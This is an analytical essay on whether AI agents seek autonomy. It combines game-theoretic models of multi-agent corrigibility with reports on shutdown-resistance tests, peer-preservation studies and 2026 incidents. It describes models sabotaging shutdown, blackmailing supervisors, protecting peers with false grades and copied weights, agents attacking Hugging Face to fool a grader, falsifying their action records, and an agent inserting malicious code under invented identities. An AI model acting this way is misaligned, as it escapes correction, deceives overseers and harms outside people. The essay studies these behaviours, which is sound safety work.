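| Watchful peers, and a rival that exploits pauses | 6 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | Break away |

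In the last row, the peers are just as watchful as before, but the forager would lose so much food to the rival by obeying that it risks disobeying anyway. Designers could restore its reason to comply by protecting its food during pauses, which might be easier than finding better watchers.

Allies may also want a share. Going alone is worth 12 to the forager, so if allies raise its chance of success to 0.9, it can give them at most about 1.7 items when the attempt succeeds. If they ask for more, it does better without them. Help is worth more to an agent that would probably fail alone, which is one reason Anderson expects rogue groups to form around ambitious goals.

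The forager may not know whether its peers will be guards or allies. If they are all copies of one model, they could well react in the same way. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make identical choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 gave a branch of their code the same name. Suppose the forager thinks that all its peers will help with probability *q* and that all will keep watch with probability 1 − *q*. Breaking away is then worth 13.5*q* + 7.5(1 − *q*), which is more than 10 if *q* is above about 42 per cent. A forager that would itself help a peer escape has some reason to expect the same from its copies, so autonomy could become more useful as the wish for it spreads through a population.

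### When each agent would wait but the group does not

Other agents can undermine corrigibility even when all of them want what their overseer wants. The argument starts from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider an agent that can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent wants the outcome that is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, because the person will approve a good action and stop a bad one.

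Even for a single agent, this result depends on favourable conditions. According to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an analysis of a related model, small changes to three assumptions can reverse the result: that the game happens only once, that the human is rational, and that human feedback carries no penalty.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) analyses this choice when several agents face it together. It calls an agent individually corrigible if the agent would wait when all the others are off. For a group to count as corrigible, everyone waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. There must also be no other equilibrium without randomised choices in which some agent would rather act or switch off than wait.

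In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the firm gives 40 per cent of its budget to the first and 60 per cent to the second. A human manager knows the true values but makes mistakes. For instance, the manager approves a single campaign worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time when asked.

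The table gives the value each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first. It leaves out the first agent's option of scrapping its own campaign, which is never its best choice.

| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |

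If the second campaign is scrapped, the first agent prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. But if the second agent is waiting, the first prefers to launch, because it expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting. Once the first launches, the second does better by launching as well, which gives it 0.10 rather than 0.03. Neither can then gain by changing its choice alone, although both expected more when they were both waiting.

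If an agent waits, the manager might run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. It can prevent this by launching its own. Each agent thinks it is protecting the firm from the other's bad idea and the manager's mistakes, so it bypasses the manager even though it doesn't value autonomy and has no goal that conflicts with the firm's.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility carries over to a group of any size when the value of several actions together is the sum of their separate values. Each agent's action then adds the same value whatever the others do, so if waiting was best for an agent on its own, it is still best in the group.

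When the values don't add up in this way, an agent whose partner is going to act has to consider how much its own action would add. For beliefs that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where β is larger the more erratic the human is. With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent waits if it expects its action to add between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects to add 0.4 will therefore wait when alone. If the two actions together bring an extra 0.15, it expects to add 0.55 once its partner acts, so it acts too.

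The same formula shows that a partner can make an agent more willing to wait. An agent that expects to add 0.6 on its own will act without approval. But if its partner's action would interfere with its own and reduce that amount by 0.15, the agent expects to add only 0.45, so it waits.

The failure in the advertising example depends on human error. If the manager always chose the best available outcome, waiting could never do worse than launching, however the values of the campaigns combined. The example is also close to the boundary, since its expected value of 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5 and waiting alone brings an advantage of only about 0.01. The paper that presents the example reports similar failures with many other ways of combining values and describes the additive case as the exception. This doesn't show how often real agents would be close enough to the boundary for a partner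 to matter.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example with a wider margin, in which the agents serve different people. Two nations have AI systems that detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other nation gets 2. Each system would wait if the other were off. Each would also wait if it expected the other to wait, since 6 is more than 4, but would act if it expected the other to act, since 3 is more than 2. If neither will switch itself off, a system does better to wait only if it thinks the other is more than 1/3 likely to wait.

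These numbers are illustrative, but the example shows how fear of another agent's autonomy can give a system a reason to exercise its own. Both games assume that the agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. If one nation's system could go first and show that it was waiting, the other would do best to wait too. Communication could also help both systems agree to wait, but they could use it to agree to bypass their overseers, much as the sellers in the pricing experiment used their channel to fix prices.

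## What shutdown tests show about whether models value continued operation

Even if a payoff table shows that an agent has a reason to break away, we need tests to learn whether real models act on such reasons. Since 2025, several teams have given language models the chance to prevent a shutdown, and many models have taken it. A model might do so because it values continued operation for its own sake (a terminal goal) or because it needs to keep running to finish a task (an instrumental goal). It might also have misread its instructions and concluded that the user wants it to carry on. Or it might be following a pattern from its training text, which is full of stories about people and machines fighting for their lives.

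The behaviour looks the same in every case, so researchers have to change the test and see whether the resistance survives.

| Why the model resists | No task to finish | Clear order that shutdown comes first | Another agent faces shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values running for its own sake | Resists | Resists only if it values running more than obeying | Has no direct reason to interfere |
| It needs to finish a task | Complies | Resists only if it values the task more than obeying | Interferes only if it needs the other agent |
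| It misread its instructions | Probably complies | Complies | Complies if the order is clear |
| It is continuing a familiar story | Resists if the scene resembles one | May resist | May resist, since stories also reward loyalty |

Imitation of stories is the hardest explanation to test, because almost any outcome matches some story. Researchers can describe the same shutdown in dull, routine language, which removes the cue to imitate a story without changing the consequences for the model.

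Shutdown tests could also measure what a model would give up to keep running. In an earlier example, one forager gave up three items of food a day to keep its designers out, which a desire for food can't explain. An equivalent test for a language model would guarantee that another copy will finish the task at least as well. If the model believes the guarantee and still resists shutdown, it must have some goal besides getting the task done.

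### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, tested how models respond when a shutdown interrupts their work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) calls this the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Palisade gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would switch the model off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

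Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with the task. According to Thorstad, it resisted 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

The position of the instruction mattered too. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 92.6 to 97 per cent when Palisade put the order to comply in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model. A strong and stable wish to survive probably wouldn't depend so much on the wording and position of a sentence. But misunderstanding doesn't obviously explain why a more authoritative order would increase resistance. Live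 Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade thought survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions couldn't account for everything.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a reply from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The team ran each version of a similar test 1,000 times on Google's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

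| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning arrives during the task | 7% |
| Model also knows in advance that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Model knows that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown arrives after the model has finished its task | 100% |

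The 7 per cent figure overstates the model's resistance to shutdown. The team counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including saving results or submitting answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clarified instructions.

The team also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before acting. When the model had advance warning and still failed to comply, it always wrote that it needed to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of these cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. That leaves about 18 runs in 1,000 in which it failed to comply without raising this possibility. The suspicion might not have caused the resistance, but researchers can learn little about how a model would respond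 to a real threat if it thinks it is playing a game.

These results are good evidence that unfinished work caused most of the resistance, but they can't rule out a weak wish to keep running. Suppose one model gives finishing its task a weight of 6, an unclear order to stop a weight of 5 and a clear order a weight of 10. A second model has the same weights but also gives running for its own sake a weight of 1. Both models would resist the unclear order and obey the clear one, so their behavior wouldn't show which of them had the extra wish.

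| Situation | First model's reasons to resist | Second model's reasons to resist | Reasons to stop | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task, unclear order | 6 | 7 | 5 | Both resist |
| Unfinished task, clear order | 6 | 7 | 10 | Both comply |
| Finished task, unclear order | 0 | 1 | 5 | Both comply |
| No task, no order | 0 | 1 | 0 | Only the second resists |

The Google DeepMind experiments covered only situations like the first three, in which the two models behave identically. The team accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation is possible but concludes that this environment is too noisy to measure one. A very rare tendency to resist could also go undetected in 1,000 runs.

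### Whether this counts as instrumental convergence

A reader of the Google DeepMind article objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong word for the team's finding. The reader thought the models recognised that shutdown would stop them from achieving their goal, and acted on this until an explicit instruction outweighed it. The reader argued that the clarified prompt dealt with one unwanted means to an end, and that developers can't write an instruction against all the others. The reader also expected this reasoning to influence models more as laboratories trained them on longer tasks.

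A member of the team replied that stopping someone from interrupting one assigned task is much narrower than a general tendency towards self-preservation acquired through training. The reader saw no distinction, because a model that concludes on each new task that continuing to run would help is already doing what the thesis predicts.

Bostrom's thesis doesn't require a general urge to survive. Palisade's models behaved much like Omohundro's chess robot, which stays on because it can't play while it is off. But whether a model has a general urge to survive still matters for predicting what it will do next. A model that cares only about its task should lose interest in staying on when the task ends, as Gemini did, or when another model can take over.

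Thorstad is cautious for other reasons, because Palisade studied a single task and most of the resistance that remained after clarification came from one of thirteen models. He adds that the task involved no significant harm, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would resist shutdown in order to continue a catastrophe. The lack of harm matters less for the question of autonomy, since a model that avoids shutdown to finish a maths quiz has still avoided human control.

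### Replacement by a model with the same goal

Anthropic came closer to testing whether a model values survival apart from completing its task. In its best-known scenario, Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company and read emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. According to News Ghana, the model threatened to reveal the affair in about 84 per cent of runs.

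Anthropic tested 16 models in scenarios of this type. In one variation, described by VentureBeat, the company told models only that a newer and better model with the same objectives would replace them. They still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted that the replacement had the same objectives.

If a successor will pursue the same goal at least as well, the model's survival adds nothing to that goal. Resistance in this variation therefore suggests more strongly than resistance during a maths quiz that the model values survival for its own sake. But a model that distrusts its successor still has an instrumental reason to resist. The scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret affair and a shutdown planned for five o'clock, so the models may have resisted because that is how such a story would usually continue.

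Prompt wording may account for much of the behaviour in scenarios like these. In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team found that a model almost never schemed to preserve itself unless the prompt emphasised the importance of its goal (Fortune, 2026). The team added that companies hardly ever use such language in their prompts.

### Protecting another model

An agent that sabotages its own task to save another agent can't be doing it to finish the task. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in eight models: OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and three models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. They call it peer-preservation when one AI model protects another from shutdown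 or deletion.

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the set-up in detail. In several scenarios, a model at a fictional company has to grade another agent's work. The company shuts down any agent that scores below a threshold, and this agent's true score is too low, so an honest grade will lead to its shutdown. Some versions also let the model change the setting that controls the shutdown. In other scenarios, the model has to clear or transfer files on a server that is about to close. Those files include the other agent's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

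The model learns about its peer from a stored memory of games in which each could trust or exploit the other. A good peer has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. Nobody asks the model to protect the peer or promises it anything for doing so.

All eight models protected themselves and their peers in some of the scenarios, by giving misleading grades, interfering with the shutdown, pretending to comply or copying weights elsewhere. They protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative ones more often. Gemini 3 Flash interfered about 15 per cent of the time when the other AI was not a partner, according to Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, and 99.7 per cent of the time for a peer it had got on well with, according to Fortune. TechRadar gives a rate of 95 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

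The presence of a peer also made models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, hardly ever disabled its own shutdown mechanism when alone but did so noticeably more often with a peer. Concern for the peer doesn't explain this by itself. The model might think the peer depends on it, or the mention of a second AI might make the scenario more like a story about machines and the people who control them.

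Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing tasks or goals, so the Google DeepMind finding about such language doesn't readily explain the results. The standard prompt did tell models that they should keep working until they had nothing left to do and that they needed no permission to complete an assigned task. This could encourage a model to act on its own initiative, but it gives the model no reason to protect a peer. The follow-up includes runs without this passage.

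Its other controls test rival explanations. The researchers replaced the peer's weights with a database of customer transactions, because a model that rescued the database too might only be protecting valuable data. They paired models from different companies to see whether the behaviour occurred only when the peer was a copy. They also made the model choose between its peer and a trusted human partner, to test whether concern for an AI can outweigh concern for a person.

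Potter and colleagues don't claim to know the motive. They told Fortune (2026) that models might have learned from human writing to protect others, as people protect relatives and even strangers, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something resembling solidarity. Duke University (2026) describes the possibility that safety training against causing harm has spread to cases its designers never considered, so that a model treats deleting a peer as harmful. The Claude models' behaviour fits this explanation best. They often objected openly that shutting down another AI was unethical, and sometimes treated the peer as a being that deserved protection.

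The paper calls peer-preservation an unassigned goal, which is reasonable if it means only that models acted to keep the peer running, against their instructions. That leaves open whether they valued the peer's survival in itself or were trying to avoid doing harm. A model that applies its aversion to harm too broadly might have no interest in its own freedom, and its developers could perhaps correct it by teaching it when shutdown is harmless. Until they did, a company couldn't rely on the model's report about a peer that should be shut down.

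### Agents with nothing to finish

Researchers from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford gave agents no task that a shutdown could interrupt and told them only to examine their surroundings. Across 17 models, agents sabotaged the shutdown of another agent in 38.3 per cent of runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. These figures come from etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site Golem.de.

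If that description is accurate, these agents resisted when they had no task to finish, so a wish to finish an assigned task can't explain the result. Gemini, by contrast, stopped resisting once its maths problems were done. The researchers also varied the conditions, which narrows down what could have caused the sabotage.

| Change | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|
| More agents take part | Rises |
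| The shutdown seems more final | Rises |
| The agent due for shutdown is a stranger | Falls |
| The researchers explicitly forbid interference | Falls but continues |
| The agents have an unrelated task | Almost disappears |
| The agents' own task triggers the shutdown | Rises again |
| The surroundings present shutdown as routine | Falls considerably |

Some agents ignored an explicit ban, so misunderstanding can't fully explain the sabotage. The effect of an unrelated task suggests that whatever caused the sabotage was weak, like the wish with a weight of 1 in the earlier example. Yet the sabotage returned when the task itself caused the shutdown. The unrelated task may have only distracted the agents, without changing how they would respond if they had to think about the shutdown.

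An agent told only to look around still has a small task, and it might infer another from the most striking thing it finds, such as a partner's approaching shutdown. Some of the interference could then be a guess at what the researchers wanted, much as Gemini suspected a puzzle. This would explain why giving agents another task nearly ended the interference, but not why they sabotaged a partner's shutdown more often than a stranger's.

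Many of the results are consistent with models imitating human stories, in which death is final and friends matter more than strangers. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), an interview with the Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff, describes the agents' language as emotional, and its headline says they speak of murder. A model that calls a shutdown murder may be borrowing from fiction, but it could also be using human words for a concern that affects its behavior.

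Presenting shutdown as routine reduced the sabotage, as we would expect if the agents were following a story. But people usually expect to restart a machine after a routine shutdown, so the agents may also have thought their partner had less to lose. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing a permanent shutdown described in dull terms with a temporary one described dramatically. Agents that care about their partner's survival should resist the permanent shutdown more, while agents following a story should respond more to the dramatic one.

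Protecting a partner also differs from seeking autonomy for oneself, since an agent could care about its partner and still accept its own shutdown. But if every agent in a group protects the others, each becomes harder to switch off, whether or not any wanted that for itself.

### A simulated society

The shutdown experiments are short and present the model with an obvious dilemma. Emergence, a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications, ran a much longer and less structured experiment. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes seven identical simulated worlds that ran for 16 days, each with different models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Emergence introduced disruptions such as phishing attacks and misinformation.

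According to Emergence, agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide what they were doing and developed a language that human observers found hard to follow. When they believed people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

An experiment like this can show that agents sometimes develop an interest in survival over a long period among other agents, but it does much less to explain why. After days in a simulated world, agents may have projects, possessions and allies, which give them instrumental reasons to continue. They may also be playing characters who want to live, because the setting lends itself to that. To tell these explanations apart, Emergence would have to run several copies of each world and remove the agents' projects in some of them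 before announcing the shutdown.

The published account also gives no figure for how often agents looked for ways to survive, and it comes from the company that ran the simulation. The vote is at least some evidence that models don't always side with one another. Potter and colleagues likewise found that a model's history with a peer affected how often it protected that peer.

Emergence says its agents adapted over time as they interacted. This doesn't necessarily mean that training among other agents changed their goals, because an agent that keeps a record of past events can respond differently on the sixteenth day than on the first even if its underlying model is the same.

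### From testing among peers to training among them

All these experiments put already-trained models into a new situation. If a model resists shutdown more with a peer than without one, that shows how it responds to a peer, but not whether training among other agents caused that response.

Comparing models from different companies doesn't show whether multi-agent training leads models to protect their peers. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct subagents, but all eight models in the peer-preservation study protected peers, including several whose makers have disclosed no such training. All eight also learned from large amounts of human text, and their makers trained them to be helpful and avoid harm. Any of this could produce loyalty to a peer without multi-agent training.

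A laboratory could copy a partly trained model, then train one copy alone and the other among agents, for the same length of time and on tasks of similar difficulty. It could then test how much each copy resists shutdown, with and without a peer present and with and without a task to finish. If the copy trained among agents resisted more than the other only when peers were present, it might have learned to protect its partners or follow their lead. There would be much stronger evidence that this training had taught it to value its own continuation if it also resisted more when it was alone, had nothing to finish and knew that a successor shared its goals.

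## What agents did in the multi-agent incidents of 2026

Unlike many shutdown tests, the multi-agent incidents of 2026 were not designed to test what AI systems want or to tempt them, and some of the agents' actions affected real companies and people. But the incidents had no control runs, so we can only infer the agents' motives from their actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

An agent that wants freedom for its own sake should keep its freedom even when that no longer helps with any task. An agent that cares only about its task should get around only the controls that block that task. An agent that follows its peers should change its behavior when they do, even if the change doesn't help with its own task.

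### How the attack on Hugging Face began

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, OpenAI gave each agent a program with a known flaw and told it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

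Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could never yield the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same internal server and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, according to METR, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code.

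The agents had fewer restraints than the models OpenAI sells. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring systems for these tests and used models with "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. OpenAI still had some general security monitoring, which raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July about agents in earlier runs. Staff let the tests continue after the first alert. They took the affected server offline after the second and resumed testing on 7 July.

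### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored. METR reports that within four hours they had found a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a grader would review the record of their work and reject a flag obtained this way. They hoped material on Hugging Face would show them how the grader worked, so that they could fool it.

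Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get past a grading check that OpenAI wasn't using. They could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
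| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR's analysis classified about 60 of the agents as motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 as motivated mainly by solutions or records. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass the test. Freedom from control doesn't appear among the reasons, but the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail and could have missed an uncommon motive.

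The 66 agents interested in infrastructure and passwords come closest to fitting Bostrom's thesis. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something worth sharing. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

One agent's behaviour suggests that access was only a means to an end. It had directed much of the group's research, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to exploit. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents it sent to look found no connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may only have run out of working time.

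OpenAI also found that training had rewarded agents for getting past limits. In one case, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full administrator rights and changed the time. Training rewarded this, and similar behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

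That agent escaped a restriction for the sake of a timestamp. But getting past restrictions helps with many tasks, so by Ngo's reasoning a model repeatedly rewarded for it could come to value it for its own sake. OpenAI's records show the behaviour becoming more frequent, but that would happen whether the model had acquired a new goal or only a useful habit. OpenAI could test which it is by giving the model a task it can easily complete within its restrictions and seeing whether it still tries to remove them.

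### How the agents treated their own survival

The behavior of some of these agents shows that they did not value their own continuation above everything else. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more time. In one of the experiments that agents ran to their own detriment, a coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer accepted. Another agent worried about giving up the great deal of working time it had left, but decided that the sacrifice was "rational".

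Many volunteers thought they had already ruined their chance of passing the test by looking at a flag they weren't supposed to have. They had little to lose on the test, so their choices are fairly good evidence of whether they wanted to keep running for some other reason. At least one was reluctant, writing that its "gut says don't throw away" the time it had left, but it went through with the experiment because it had promised to and the others would benefit. It might have had a weak wish to continue, or some remaining hope of passing.

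### How they treated the people in charge

The agents generally knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Recognizing this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because this would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that suggested it dropped the idea.

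No agent is known to have reported the group, and in about 1,300 transcripts METR found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, or saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as though it were the proper authority.

The agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries, all apparently small tests. People are less able to correct an agent when they can't trust its record, so this was autonomy-seeking by the definition used here. But the agents were trying to deceive the imaginary grader. METR found that they rarely thought about hiding from people, and they seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, where they discussed the tampering openly. METR cautions that its searches might have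 missed subtler deception.

The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment for reasons that METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them waited for their access to return, and one told the others that a password no longer worked. Meanwhile, agents had gone back to breaking into OpenAI's own server, and OpenAI reports that they compromised more of its infrastructure over the following days. Studying that period, which the independent investigation didn't cover, might reveal more about how agents respond when people start to cut them off.

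### Following the group

After the attack began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined it, most of them quickly. Some gave little thought to whether it would help them. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

That sentence contains both a task motive and a social one. In METR's classification, far more agents mentioned the scorer than mentioned helping others or carrying out an assignment. But an agent can also get its sense of what will work or what is acceptable from its peers, and then describe the plan as its own. If hundreds of agents are looking for information about the scorer in the same place, a newcomer may conclude that the information is probably there.

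Running the same impossible tasks with and without a message board would show how much the group mattered. If isolated agents attacked outside companies nearly as often, persistence would explain most of the behaviour. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, but they also had more time to find it.

### Mythos 5 and the open-source project

Later that month, agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

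In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

Agents in this test also cooperated without permission. One left public messages offering to work with any agent that had the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used these. Anderson considers this coordination less serious than that of the Hugging Face agents. An agent could also reuse a ready-made account to save effort, without any loyalty to whoever set it up.

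AISI attributes the behaviour to the task. As with ExploitGym, some of the agents had reason to think they couldn't succeed within the rules, because of an error in their instructions. But the behaviour also occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

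The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. A genie in a folk tale grants a wish as worded, even if harm results, and can do so without wanting to be free of its master. The comparison fits AISI's finding that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's systems.

The agent that edited the traces of its actions did more than the Hugging Face agents to avoid correction by people, since the maintainer it was deceiving could have stopped it and eventually did. It seems to have sought freedom from interference so that it could finish its task. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, the episode is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real.

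### Whether rogue groups grow more ambitious

The goals in these incidents were modest, but Anderson argues that groups of agents acting without authorisation will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. His argument rests on how groups form, how their goals drift and which groups survive. He says it loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how swarms of agents could lead indirectly to an AI takeover.

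Groups form when agents need help, and agents with ambitious goals need it more often. Suppose 90 agents have modest goals and succeed alone 95 per cent of the time, while 10 have ambitious goals and succeed alone 20 per cent of the time. On average, 4.5 modest agents and 8 ambitious ones need help, so ambitious agents make up 64 per cent of those looking for partners. If better models raise the success rates to 99 and 50 per cent, only 0.9 modest agents and 5 ambitious ones need help, and the share of ambitious agents rises to about 85 per cent.

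The Hugging Face agents sought one another out when they were stuck, as Anderson's argument would lead us to expect, but they were stuck because their tasks were broken. If the example included 20 more agents with modest but impossible tasks, only about 19 per cent of the agents looking for help would be ambitious, even with the better models. So groups like this one may be better evidence of faulty tests than of ambition.

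Anderson calls the idea of drift more speculative. If members of a group occasionally acquire new goals, the members with the most ambitious goals have the most reason to win others over, so those goals may spread. He acknowledges that the Hugging Face group didn't drift in this way and that the incident gives "mixed evidence" for his claim overall. The group's methods became more ambitious, from asking for hints to compromising another company, but its purpose was still to pass a test, as we would expect if access and resources were only instrumental goals.

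Selection could matter if people shut down some groups and miss others, because the remaining groups would be more persistent and better hidden. Anderson points out that agents set up a new message board after OpenAI had wiped the old one, but the group that used the old board didn't survive to rebuild it. OpenAI had trained the research model while an unauthorised board existed, and new agents based on that model started another when they needed help. The model had kept its habit of leaving messages, which doesn't require ambition.

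Training could still pass such habits on. Anderson expects accounts of the attack to enter the training data of future models, where they might make forming groups seem like normal behaviour for an AI. He doesn't expect a large effect from a single incident but thinks repeated ones could reinforce the tendency from one generation of models to the next.

### Misalignment that depends on the situation

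Anderson draws attention to context-dependent misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, but only under certain conditions. For example, a model might do honest work for nearly every customer but become determined to cheat when it has an impossible task, plenty of time and a message from a peer that has found a way to do so. Many other accounts of the danger from AI involve a model that pursues a hidden goal in every situation.

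OpenAI has some evidence that conditions matter this much, though it describes its measurements as preliminary. After the attack, it measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A model with a constant wish for freedom might also behave better in those conditions if it expected closer supervision. But the Hugging Face agents wrote openly about breaking the rules, which doesn't suggest they were hiding such a wish.

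Agents can act together against their operators even if none of them has a stable goal of autonomy. It may be enough that they are copies of one model in the same situation. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong on a given day, and an attack needs at least 50 of them. If they go wrong independently, about 10 will do so each day, and the number will almost never reach 50. If a shared condition makes them all go wrong together, there is a 1 per cent chance each day that all 1,000 will do so, and otherwise none will.

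Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Unwanted ideas could pass from agent to agent, as they seem to have done on the message board. He cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that such spread is currently easy to prevent, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate. Alternatively, many agents could come across the same trigger without communicating, in a place they all use, such as a company's shared code.

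In some cases the agents needn't ever have an unwanted goal. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude for espionage by having it split the work into harmless-looking pieces, which they gave to separate subagents. Together, the agents did something a single agent might have refused to do, and people directed them throughout.

A company's safety case may correctly state that a model shows no consistent goal across situations and still fail to rule out an attack like the one in July. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, calls that attack a major warning shot.

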